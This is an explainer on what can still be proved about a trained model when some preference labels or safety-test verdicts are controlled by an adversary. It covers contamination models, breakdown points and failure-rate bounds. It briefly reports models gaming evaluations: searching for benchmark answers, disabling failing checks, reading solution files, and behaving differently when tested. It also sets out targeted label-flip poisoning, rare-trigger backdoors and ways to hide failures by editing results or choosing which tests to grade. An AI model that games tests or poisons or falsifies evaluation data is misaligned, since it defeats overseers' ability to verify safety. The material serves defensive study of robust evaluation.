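# Safety guarantees when part of the evaluation or feedback data is compromised

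## How feedback and evaluation data are made, and what a guarantee must state

Developers train AI systems on judgements of the systems' outputs and use further judgements to test the trained systems. The judges are paid raters, members of the public and other AI models, and some of them may be dishonest. Researchers who study safety guarantees under compromised data ask what can still be proved about a model when an adversary controls up to a stated share of the judgements. For example, they might ask what is known about a language model that passes 10,000 safety tests when up to 5% of the graders may be hostile.

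The question has no single answer because it leaves out how many tests the hostile graders handled and whether they could choose them. If they handled 5% of the tests, they could have hidden up to 500 failures. "Known" is also vague. It could mean knowing the failure rate on prompts like these, or knowing that one particular user will get a safe response next week, which requires much stronger evidence.

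### How feedback becomes a trained model

Feedback starts with a prompt, such as a question about which painkiller is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. The model writes two responses. Response A suggests paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist, while response B recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. A rater picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice form a preference pair, and a training set contains many such pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes interfaces where raters mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a choice between A and B before training.

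Most of the theory assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is a hidden score called the reward, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 prefer A. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because only the gap matters. The other 27 raters pick B in good faith, so a single hostile label looks exactly like an honest minority one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the formula as a claim that human values can be reduced to one number. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values.

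Developers can use the pairs to fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score per response. They choose its parameters to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. A label flip is a corruption that reverses the preference but leaves the responses unchanged. If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes 0.31 to this loss, and flipping its label raises that to 1.31. The increase equals the gap between the scores, so a flip raises the loss most on the pairs where the reward model is most confident.

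Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model to maximise the average score the reward model gives its responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on.

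Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, this simpler loss has the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

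Either way, the result is a policy (a model seen as a rule for choosing responses), and each corrupted label goes into the same loss as the uncorrupted ones.

### How test results become a failure rate

Evaluation follows similar steps. An evaluator gives the model a test item, typically a prompt, and records the response. A grader compares the response with an answer key or a rubric (a written list of criteria) and issues a verdict. Software then turns the verdicts into a failure rate or, when several models are compared, a ranking. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

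Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an evaluation that sends the model harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 99.53% on the company's consumer site, with a margin of 0.08 points, and 94.67% through the programming interface without a system prompt. The consumer-site failure rate was therefore 0.47%, so an adversary who controlled, for example, 5% of those verdicts would control more than ten times as many verdicts as there were reported failures. The 0.08-point margin accounts for chance variation but not for false verdicts.

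The verdicts also depend on where the evaluator sets the boundary between passing and failing. In one scenario the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, so many such responses counted as failures, including ones that actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient rubric, applied honestly, would have given the same responses a better score. For longer conversations, a second Claude model plays the user, following a specification written by policy experts, and each risk area has its own rubric. The final percentage is reliable only if each of these components works as intended.

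### Where an adversary can enter

| Point of entry | What the adversary can change | How far one compromise reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rater | Choices or verdicts on the items that rater sees | One person's share of the work |
| A labelling vendor | Labels, instructions to raters, sometimes the items | A batch, or a whole contract |
| An automated grader | Any verdict it issues | Possibly every verdict |
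| A public voter | Votes between models | One account's votes, times the number of accounts |
| The results file | Recorded verdicts, after honest grading | Any entry in the file |

Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Some data companies have delivered what they owed only after customers threatened legal or financial action. A buyer who routinely discards bad batches has a hard time telling sabotage from these ordinary failures. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for both preference selection and safety evaluation, so a compromised platform that supplied both kinds of work could corrupt a model's training and then make the model look safe in evaluation.

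Automated graders are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His book's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Bias is worse for robustness because the individual quirks of a hundred independent raters partly cancel out, while a single grader with a blind spot repeats its mistake on every item of the relevant kind. An adversary who finds the blind spot can exploit it without corrupting anything else.

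*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample. This protects well against a judge that is generally poor, but much less well against rare, deliberate errors. If one verdict in 1,000 is false, a random check of 200 verdicts has only about an 18% chance of including a false one.

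With public voting, the evaluator doesn't control who grades the responses. On Arena, a popular site for comparing models, visitors see two responses and vote for one or declare a tie, and nobody hired them or gave them a rubric. Someone who can edit the results file can change the scores without influencing any grader. The same best-practice document recommends keeping full logs of the model's responses and the judge's assessments, along with the versions of the model and the test code. The logs are meant for reproducibility, and they help against tampering only if the person who can edit the results cannot also edit the logs.

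The tested model can also cause a wrong verdict, even when the grader is uncompromised. The document lists examples in which models searched for benchmark answers online, disabled failing checks, or found solution files in the test environment.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about compromised data must state what the adversary may change, how much of it they may change, which property it protects, and the probability that the protection holds.

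Two published results show how different the choices can be. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the attacker read the whole dataset and then rewrite some of it at will, both the recorded behaviour and the label. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, allow label flips and nothing else. A proof against flips is no help against a vendor who writes new responses, so the match between the permitted change and the real point of entry matters as much as the size of the bound. (Robust statisticians have standard models for this, which differ mainly in what the adversary sees before acting.)

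The amount of corruption is usually given as a fraction ε, the largest share of data points or raters that the analysis lets the adversary control. Mandal and colleagues allow changes to εN of N preference pairs. Yang and colleagues allow K flips, so with 10,000 pairs and ε = 5%, K would be 500. The unit should be specified because a small share of raters can produce a larger share of the data. Suppose 100 graders share 10,000 tests, and five hostile graders volunteer for 400 tests each. They issue 2,000 verdicts, so 5% of the graders produce 20% of the data. Neither paper derives ε or K from observation. The defender has to get the value elsewhere, and if the true value is higher, the theorem no longer applies.

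Readers can most easily overestimate a theorem by misreading which property it protects. Mandal and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap, which is the expected reward of a good target policy minus that of the policy their method learns. Yang and colleagues bound the distance between the model their defence learns from attacked labels and the model ordinary DPO would have learned from clean ones. The second bound does not establish that the clean data were any good. If honest raters preferred confident medical advice, the robustly trained model would learn that preference too.

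A claim about how often a model fails on future prompts has to generalise from a sample, and an unlucky sample can mislead even when every grader is honest, so such claims come with a confidence level such as 95%. The bound of Yang and colleagues has no confidence level because it compares two training runs on the same prompts and responses, and holds for every possible set of at most K flips. But the proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features up to a normalising constant. Large language models trained end to end are not log-linear, and beyond that class the paper has only preliminary experiments on small nonlinear policies.

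### Estimates, average behaviour and single outputs

Guarantees protect three kinds of properties. Some concern an estimate computed from the data, such as a failure rate, the parameters of a reward model, or a leaderboard score. Others, such as the suboptimality gap, concern average behaviour, meaning how well a policy does over a whole distribution of prompts. The most specific properties require one particular output, such as the response to a given prompt, to stay the same whatever the adversary does within the budget. A proved statement of this form, covering every corruption within a budget, is usually called a certificate.

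A reward model can be accurate on the responses that raters compared and still lead to poor average behaviour, because training can push the policy towards responses that few raters saw. Proofs about learned policies therefore have to assume some amount of coverage, which is how well the collected data represent the behaviour of the policies in question. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that, even without an adversary, preference labels do not determine the reward outside the coverage of the data.

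Average behaviour can look fine while particular outputs are terrible. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 preference pairs concern drug interactions, as the warfarin question does, and that each has an honest reward gap of 1 in favour of the safer response. An adversary with a 5% budget controls 500 labels. If these were random flips scattered over the whole dataset, they would shrink a typical gap from 1 to about 0.89, which hardly matters. But if the adversary uses all 500 on the drug questions to favour the worse response, and leaves the other 9,000 pairs untouched, the safer response gets only about 37% of the choices on those questions. The best-fitting reward gap is then −0.55, so the reward model scores ibuprofen above the safer response.

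An average over all prompts would understate the damage, and might not reveal a backdoor at all. A backdoor is behaviour learned from malicious training examples that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a failure rate of 100% on triggered prompts adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the overall rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But worst-case statistics cover only the test items that someone thought to include.

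Some results fall between these kinds. Yang and colleagues use their bound on the parameters to derive a limit on how much the response probabilities for any fixed prompt can change. This is more specific than an average over prompts, but the attack can still make a bad response somewhat more likely, and a model that samples its responses will sometimes produce it.

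## What the adversary is allowed to change

Contamination models differ in what the adversary may do to the data (add, remove, relabel or replace) and in how much of the data it sees first. An oblivious adversary must plan its changes before the data arrive, while an adaptive one chooses them after seeing the whole dataset. In the examples below, a developer buys 1,000 preference pairs about medicines and assumes that a fraction ε = 5% of them, or about 50, may be bad. D is the distribution of honest pairs.

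### Six contamination models

Under Huber contamination, every pair comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)D + εE

where E is any distribution the adversary likes. Someone might script a set of fake rater accounts before the project starts, and those accounts might go on to supply 5% of the pairs. They add bad pairs but can't touch anyone else's work. The number of bad pairs is random. It averages 50 but could easily be 43 or 57.

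Malicious noise is a model from learning theory in which the adversary can corrupt pairs one at a time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* as drawing each pair honestly, then with probability ε letting the adversary replace it with any pair. The adversary knows the earlier pairs but not the later ones. This resembles a platform that assigns tasks at random, where 5% of them go to a hostile rater who can read what others have already delivered. Because the positions are chosen at random, the adversary can't target a particular honest pair, so Blanc and colleagues treat malicious noise as a way of adding data.

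Subtractive contamination only removes data. An oblivious adversary restricts D to an event with probability at least 1 − ε, and an adaptive one deletes up to εn of the n finished pairs. For example, a hostile quality checker could reject 50 pairs in which raters preferred the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, and the labels that reached the developer would all still be honest.

Learning theorists call label flips agnostic noise. In the oblivious version, the labels follow a rule g that disagrees with the honest rule f on at most an ε share of items, so P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) ≤ ε, where each item x is a prompt with its two responses. In the adaptive version, a hostile rater looks through the finished set and reverses any 50 labels. Yang and colleagues defend against an adaptive attack. The adaptive version suits preference data better, because honest raters disagree and there may be no single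 rule f.

The fifth model uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The adversary may replace D with any D′ within distance ε. Equivalently, draws from D and D′ can be matched so that they differ with probability at most ε. For example, a vendor might make this kind of change by quietly rewriting the rater instructions before work begins, so that 5% of pairs are rated differently.

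Under strong contamination, the adversary can inspect all 1,000 pairs and then replace any 50 with anything. Someone with write access to the delivered file can do this. Mandal and colleagues assume this model. Learning theorists use a nearly identical model called nasty noise, in which the number of replaced examples follows a binomial distribution with mean εn instead of having a fixed cap of εn.

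These models are partially ordered by strength. Huber contamination, oblivious removal and oblivious label flips each move at most an ε share of the probability, so the total variation model includes all three. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that the total variation model is strictly stronger than Huber's, because the adversary can remove honest data as well as add false data. Strong contamination is at the top of the order, so a proof against it covers the other five models at the same ε, apart from small differences in how the models count corrupted points. The weaker models have no general ranking, because an adversary who deletes pairs can't write false ones, and one who flips labels can't invent new responses. No model of false labels covers an AI system that behaves differently when tested, since every verdict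 on its behavior during the test can be correct.

### One hundred ratings, ten of them hostile

Suppose 100 people rate one response from 0 to 10. If all were honest, ten would give it a 5, twenty a 6, forty a 7, twenty an 8 and ten a 9. The mean, the median and the 10% trimmed mean would all be 7. The trimmed mean drops the ten lowest and ten highest ratings and averages the other eighty.

| | Mean | Median | 10% trimmed mean |
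| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ratings honest | 7.00 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Ten zeros join 90 typical honest ratings | 6.30 | 7 | 6.76 |
| Ten zeros replace the ten 9s | 6.10 | 7 | 6.63 |
| Ten entries of −1,000 replace the ten 9s | −93.90 | 7 | 6.63 |

Replacing ratings does more damage than adding them because it also removes the most favourable honest ratings. The last row assumes that the software does not check the range. Trimming discards the out-of-range entries, but it also discards ten honest 8s from the top, so the trimmed mean is still too low. The median stays the same in every case because the middle honest ratings are all 7s. The adversary would need to replace 20 ratings to lower the median to 6.5.

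The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must alter to push an estimate arbitrarily far from its value on the unaltered data. For the mean of 100 numbers that can take any value, it is 1/100. For the 10% trimmed mean, it is 11/100, because trimming removes only the ten largest and ten smallest values. For the median, it is 50/100.

An analyst who expects 10% contamination should trim comfortably more than 10% of the ratings from each end. In a sample of 100, trimming 10% from each end prevents breakdown under strong contamination with a cap of ten hostile ratings. But under Huber contamination the number of hostile ratings varies, and there is about a 42% chance of eleven or more.

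An estimate can also be badly wrong without breaking down. For example, an adversary who replaces the 49 highest ratings with zeros lowers the median from 7 to 5, but this is not a breakdown under the definition.

More data doesn't remove the remaining error either. Suppose that honest ratings follow a normal distribution and that 10% of all ratings are hostile and extremely high. Even with unlimited data, the median is 0.14 standard deviations too high under Huber contamination. If the adversary can also remove the lowest 10% of honest ratings, as the total variation model allows, the error is 0.25 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no estimator can eliminate this kind of error. If two normal distributions have means that differ by an amount proportional to ε, the adversary can choose noise for each that makes the two mixtures identical, so no amount of data can distinguish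 them.

If the analyst knows only that the standard deviation of the honest data is at most σ, the best achievable error is of order σ√ε, so cutting ε by a factor of 100 cuts the error only by a factor of ten. The trimmed mean achieves this error in one dimension, but in many dimensions the obvious extensions of the median can do much worse.

### Why one half is the ceiling

Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a short argument for the limit. It compares two altered copies of 100 honest ratings. In the first copy, ratings 1 to 50 are a million higher than the honest ones. In the second, ratings 51 to 100 are a million lower. Every rating in the first copy is therefore a million higher than in the second, so any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data must give answers a million apart. At least one of those answers is half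 a million or more from the estimate on the honest ratings, although only half of the ratings were altered in each copy.

Someone who sees only the first copy can't tell which half is honest. A method that may return two candidate answers could include the right one, but a single answer would be a guess.

The argument needs translation equivariance, meaning that adding a constant to every rating adds the same constant to the estimate. Without it, an estimator could always return 7, which would never break down but would be useless. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, also point out that prior knowledge of the range can give a breakdown point of 1, because an estimate confined to a range can't go to infinity. On an enforced scale from 0 to 10, even the mean has a breakdown point of 1.

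Oja suggests asking when the set of values the adversary can produce stops depending on the honest data. On the 0 to 10 scale, 51 hostile raters can set the median to any value, but they can move the mean only between 3.03 and 8.93. The median is the better defence against a small hostile minority, but against a majority on a bounded scale the mean keeps more of the honest information.

The breakdown point is even less informative about reward models. Fitting one under the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, for which Davies and Gather construct an estimator with a breakdown point of 1 − k/n, where k is the number of input variables. The estimator adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. But reversing every label also reverses the sign of every coefficient, so the fitted model can prefer the wrong responses while its coefficients stay finite. In the drug-interaction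 example, 500 flipped labels changed a reward gap from 1 to −0.55, which is a serious failure but doesn't count as a breakdown because the gap is still finite.

### Does it matter whether the adversary sees the data?

Whether the adversary is adaptive or oblivious matters a great deal for a badly designed procedure. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that accepts a long series of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary, who can only tamper with the coin before the tosses, hardly changes the chance of acceptance, which stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and then get either result by changing at most 50 tosses.

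The same paper proved that this can't happen with statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. They can estimate the mean, or the share of ratings below a threshold, which an analyst can use to find the median. These algorithms behave much the same against either adversary without modification. The paper also conjectured that every other procedure could be modified to achieve this.

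Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it for all types of corruption. Their repair is simple. If a procedure needs n data points, collect a larger number m, let the adversary corrupt them, then pick n at random and run the procedure on those. With both adversaries playing their best, the probability of any given outcome differs by at most δ between the adaptive case and the original oblivious one, provided that the sample has size

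m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / δ⁴)

Here d is the largest number of values that the adversary can give one data point, including its original value. For flips of a binary label, d is 2, regardless of the number of prompts. For arbitrary replacement, d is the number of possible data points, but log d grows only linearly with the length of a data point. In the coin example, the adversary can fix the count over all m tosses but not over the n tosses that are randomly drawn.

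The proof can't match each adaptive adversary with a single oblivious one. Suppose the adversary may change half of a set of fair coin tosses. An adaptive adversary can turn over the coins showing the rarer side, so that the sample is all heads or all tails, each about half the time. An oblivious adversary can't produce that pattern with any single altered coin, but a random choice between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails does produce it.

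Blanc and Valiant show that such a mixture of oblivious adversaries always exists, to within the error δ, once the data have passed through the random draw. They imagine revealing a few of the corrupted points, after which the other points in the random draw are nearly independent of each other, as they would be under an oblivious adversary. The revealed points also give little information about the rest of the clean data because there are so few of them, so for each possible set of revealed points, the result is close to something an oblivious adversary could have done. A procedure that withstands every oblivious adversary also withstands a random mixture of them.

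The guarantee requires a very large number of labels. For a procedure that needs n = 1,000 labels, n⁴ is a trillion, and δ = 0.1 multiplies that by another 10,000. A developer with 10,000 labels could use the theorem only for procedures that need about ten, even ignoring the constant and the factor for δ.

Some of this increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many templates a vendor used to write its prompts, and the true number is 10,000, all equally common. Repeats start to appear after a hundred or so draws, and the auditor can estimate the number of templates from how often they occur. An oblivious adversary who removes half of the distribution can't prevent repeats among the remaining templates, but an adaptive adversary can delete the repeats from the sample, which makes the number of templates look much larger. Blanc and Valiant prove that, up to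 logarithmic factors, estimating the size of such a set of m items takes about √m samples in the oblivious case and about m in the adaptive one. Going from √m to m squares the sample size, so the best general exponent is between 2 and their 4.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows a gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries in a more standard problem, deciding whether the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution is zero or at least a given distance from it. In some settings, n samples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but about n^(4/3) are needed against an adaptive one, so 1,000 samples become roughly 10,000. This happens even if both adversaries may only add points. The gap doesn't appear when the task is to estimate the mean, and there is strong evidence that it also disappears if the test must run in a reasonable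 time.

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a learning problem with infinitely many possible data points that can be solved when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result because their bound becomes infinite when d does. Lechner and colleagues describe the problem as somewhat contrived.

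These results bear on whether a developer should keep its data secret. Canonne and colleagues suggest secrecy as a partial defence against poisoning, the placing of malicious examples in training data. Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness, but their conclusion holds only for a developer that can collect a polynomially larger dataset. With a fixed budget for labels, secrecy could still help, at least for procedures that rely on more than averages.

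### Adding data is weaker than replacing it

Blanc and Valiant's theorem equates an adaptive adversary with an oblivious one when both may add data, or when both may replace it. It does not equate an adversary who adds data with one who replaces it.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues studied that second comparison using malicious and nasty noise. For most classification problems, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee at noise rate ε is ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise. At ε = 10%, these are about 11% and 20%. The difference can be far larger for algorithms that must run in a reasonable time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct, for any ratio r, a problem that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at 1/r of that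 rate.

The construction hides a secret key in the labels. An adversary who can only add data can give an item a false label but cannot remove the honest one, so the learner can detect the contradiction and tell that this part of the key is unreliable. If the adversary can replace the honest label, there is no contradiction to detect. The problem is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether natural problems behave like this.

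They also identify two situations in which the gap is small. In the first, the algorithm ignores contradictory pairs of examples, so an adversary who adds data can imitate a replacement by adding one false example to cancel the honest one and another to take its place. If such an algorithm tolerates 10% malicious noise, they can convert it into one that tolerates any rate of nasty noise below 5%. In the second, the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, including the one left after an adversary removes honest examples. Efficient learning is then possible under nasty noise whenever it is possible under malicious noise at the same rate, with some loss of accuracy.

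Preference data usually come from a particular set of prompts, so they are closer to the fixed-distribution case, where the gap can be large. A developer can have two raters label the same item and look for contradictions, but this works only if the adversary can't overwrite the honest label.

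## Bounding a failure rate when some test results are false

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 safety tests and the results file shows no failures. The file is evidence about p, the model's true failure rate on prompts like these, but the strength of that evidence depends on who could have falsified verdicts and whether they could choose which ones. The calculations below assume that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that at most 5% of the verdicts are false.

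### Zero failures in 10,000 tests

If every verdict is honest, a model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 the limit is 0.030%, and 3/n is a good approximation. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI assurance, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of clean trials that bound a rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, under two conditions that evaluators can easily break. The tester must fix the number of tests before seeing any results, and the items must be independent, which may not be true of prompts that share an author or a template.

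Now let hostile graders handle a random 5% of the tests and pass everything they see. This is a case of Huber contamination. Each failure still has a 95% chance of reaching an honest grader, so reported failures have a rate of at least 0.95p, and a clean file implies

0.95p ≤ 0.030%, so p ≤ 0.032%

The hostile graders have hardly any effect, because random assignment gives them only about 5% of the failures to hide. The limit would be the same even if they read every response and saved their false verdicts for the most dangerous ones.

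Someone who can read the finished file and rewrite any 500 verdicts has much more power. The tests might have produced 500 real failures, all of which the editor turned into passes. The question is then how large p can be if the honest count was 500 or fewer. The normal approximation gives

p ≤ 0.05 + 1.645 × √(0.054 × 0.946 / 10,000) ≈ 5.4%

This is about 170 times the limit under random assignment, although the number of false verdicts is the same.

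An adversary can get most of this advantage without altering the file. Suppose questions about drugs make up 5% of the prompts and graders may volunteer for subjects they know. If the hostile graders take all the drug questions, they could report no failures even if the model failed every one, so p could be about 5%.

| Source of false verdicts | Limit on p after 10,000 clean tests | Limit on p after 1,000,000 clean tests |
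| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.030% | 0.0003% |
| 5% of graders, random assignment | 0.032% | 0.0003% |
| 50% of graders, random assignment | 0.060% | 0.0006% |
| Graders who take every test on a subject with 5% of the prompts | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| An editor who rewrites any 5% of verdicts | 5.4% | 5.0% |

More tests help in the first three rows but not in the last two. An evaluator with money for another 990,000 tests would do better to spend some of it controlling who grades what. Assigning tests to graders at random gives a far stronger result, even with half the graders hostile, than letting graders choose their tests with 5% hostile.

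Random assignment is easily lost, for example if the grading software lets graders skip items. If p is 1%, the 10,000 tests contain about 100 failures, and hostile graders with a quota of 500 verdicts would normally receive about five of them. If they can skip items, they could keep skipping until they had found all 100. Random assignment also doesn't protect verdicts once they are stored. To keep the 0.032% limit, an evaluator needs records that nobody can alter after grading. The grading software could, for example, send each verdict to a second organisation before anyone has seen the totals.

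Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result differently, by how much more likely it is for a safer model than for a riskier one. On AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely for the safer model if the riskier model fails on 1% of prompts and the safer one on 0.5%. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, so a benchmark of this size provides little evidence about rare harms even when all the graders are honest.

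Kaur's measure extends easily to false verdicts. If 5% of graders are hostile and assignment is random, the factor of 14 falls to 12. But an editor who can rewrite 26 of the 520 verdicts can almost always erase every failure of either model, since the riskier one fails only about five times. A clean result is then equally likely for both models, so by Kaur's measure it is no evidence at all, even though the same file still bounds p at a few percent.

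Some methods correct for a grader that makes mistakes without malice. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to estimate how often an AI judge flags real failures (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags good responses (its false positive rate, FPR). To certify that a model fails less than a share α of the time, they compare the judge's reported rate with an adjusted threshold,

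α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

and then lower it further to allow for error in the two estimates. Hostile graders who pass a random 5% of the tests fit this formula, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of zero, and α′ is 0.95α as before. An editor who changes only the judge's verdicts on the large test set does not fit it. The human-labelled set would still show a good judge, while the judge's recorded TPR on the large set could be zero.

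The entire file of test results might also be forged. Han, Cheng and Jing (2026), in *Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure*, assume that with probability at most η an adversary replaces all the data. If η is well below the permitted error, accounting for this raises the limit on the failure rate only slightly. With a 1% chance of forgery and a 5% permitted error, the analyst needs a method that errs at most (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 4% of the time on genuine data. For 10,000 tests with no failures, the limit rises from 0.030% to 0.032%.

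But when η is 5%, Han and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for turning data into an interval can usefully estimate the mean of a normal distribution. If the rule ever errs on honest data, the forger can always submit data that makes it err. Errors on forged data then account for the whole 5% allowance, so any error on honest data pushes the total above it. The only fixed rule that never errs reports the entire possible range. A randomized rule can do better because the forger doesn't control its randomness. It occasionally reports the entire range and otherwise reports a slightly widened ordinary interval, and the average interval length shrinks roughly as √(log n / n).

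### The cost of not knowing the corrupted fraction

The limits so far take ε = 5% as given, but an evaluator often has no reliable value for ε. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, study how much this ignorance costs under Huber contamination. Their starting point is an identity. Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a single verdict that is a failure (1) with probability p and a pass (0) otherwise, and

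Bernoulli(0.1) = 0.9 × Bernoulli(0) + 0.1 × Bernoulli(1)

A model that fails 10% of the time and is graded honestly produces the same distribution of verdicts as a model that never fails but gets 10% of its verdicts from graders who always report a failure. If the evaluator can't rule out either case, a valid confidence interval for the failure rate p has to include both p = 0 and p = 0.1, so its length can't fall below 0.1 however many tests the evaluator runs.

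With unlimited data and a reported failure rate r, the possible values of p for a given ε run from (r − ε)/(1 − ε), or zero if that is negative, to r/(1 − ε). If r is 10% and the evaluator knows that ε is at most 0.1%, p lies between 9.91% and 10.01%. If ε could be as high as 10%, p could be anywhere from 0 to 11.1%. The range is this wide even if every grader was honest, because the evaluator cannot tell that from the verdicts.

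By the same formula, low reported rates are much less of a problem. With r = 0.1% and ε up to 10%, p lies between 0 and 0.111%. Hostile graders could have added false failures, in which case the model is safer than it looks, but they can't hide more than their share of real failures because tests are assigned at random. With no reported failures, p must be close to zero whatever ε is. Cho and colleagues give an interval for this case from 0 to 4 log(2/α)/n, where α is the permitted error, valid for any ε below one half. With 10,000 tests and α = 5%, the upper limit is 0.15%. The direct calculation in the table gives 0.060%, so their constant is loose, but both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n.

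Cho and colleagues prove how the shortest possible interval scales in each case. Leaving out constant factors, the lengths for single pass/fail verdicts are

ε known: √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n + ε

ε unknown: min(p, 1 − p) + 1/n + ε

In the second case the analyst knows only a fixed upper limit on ε, and the interval must be valid for every value below it. The term min(p, 1 − p) comes from not knowing ε, and it doesn't depend on n, so running more tests doesn't shrink it. It is large for a model that fails 10% of the time and small for one that fails 0.01% of the time. This helps safety testing, where developers most want to certify low failure rates, but it holds only if the false results are assigned at random. If someone editing the file could have chosen which verdicts to rewrite, up to half of them, a file with no recorded failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 50%.

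Evaluators can bound the failure rate more tightly by keeping each grader's verdicts together. Suppose each grader handles 100 tests and the evaluator records how many failures each one reports. If the true failure rate p is 10%, honest graders report around ten failures each, and only about 6% of them report five or fewer. If p is 5%, about 62% of honest graders report five or fewer. More than 90% of graders would have to be hostile to make a true rate of 5% look like 10%, because hostile graders can add counts of their own but can't remove the low counts that honest graders report. With single verdicts, only about 5% of graders would have to be hostile to do the same.

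For batches of m tests, the main part of the unknown-ε length becomes

√(p(1 − p)/m) × (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/m

where n is now the number of graders and ε the share of them who are hostile. Larger batches make it shorter. The model assumes that all honest graders face tests of the same average difficulty, so a grader who was given an unusually hard batch could look hostile. Cho and colleagues also describe a setting where grouping does not help. In a random network whose hostile members control all of their own links, no interval that is valid without knowing ε can get shorter as ε falls to zero.

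The logarithms come from an earlier result about averages. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, consider n measurements, such as ratings on a continuous scale, whose honest part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Up to constants, the shortest valid interval for the mean has length

ε known: 1/√n + ε

ε unknown: 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

The sample median is good enough when ε is known. For small ε and large n, the 95% interval is the median plus or minus 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε). With 10,000 ratings and ε = 1%, the interval is ±0.061, compared with ±0.020 for the mean when no rater is hostile.

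When ε is unknown, more data narrow the interval extremely slowly. Halving 1/√(log n) requires raising n to the fourth power, so an evaluator with 10,000 ratings would need 10^16. This is true even of a dataset with no corruption if the analyst cannot rule corruption out. The median is still about as accurate as any estimate can be, and computing it doesn't require ε. Cho and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for failure rates, so an evaluator can have a very accurate estimate without being able to prove how accurate it is.

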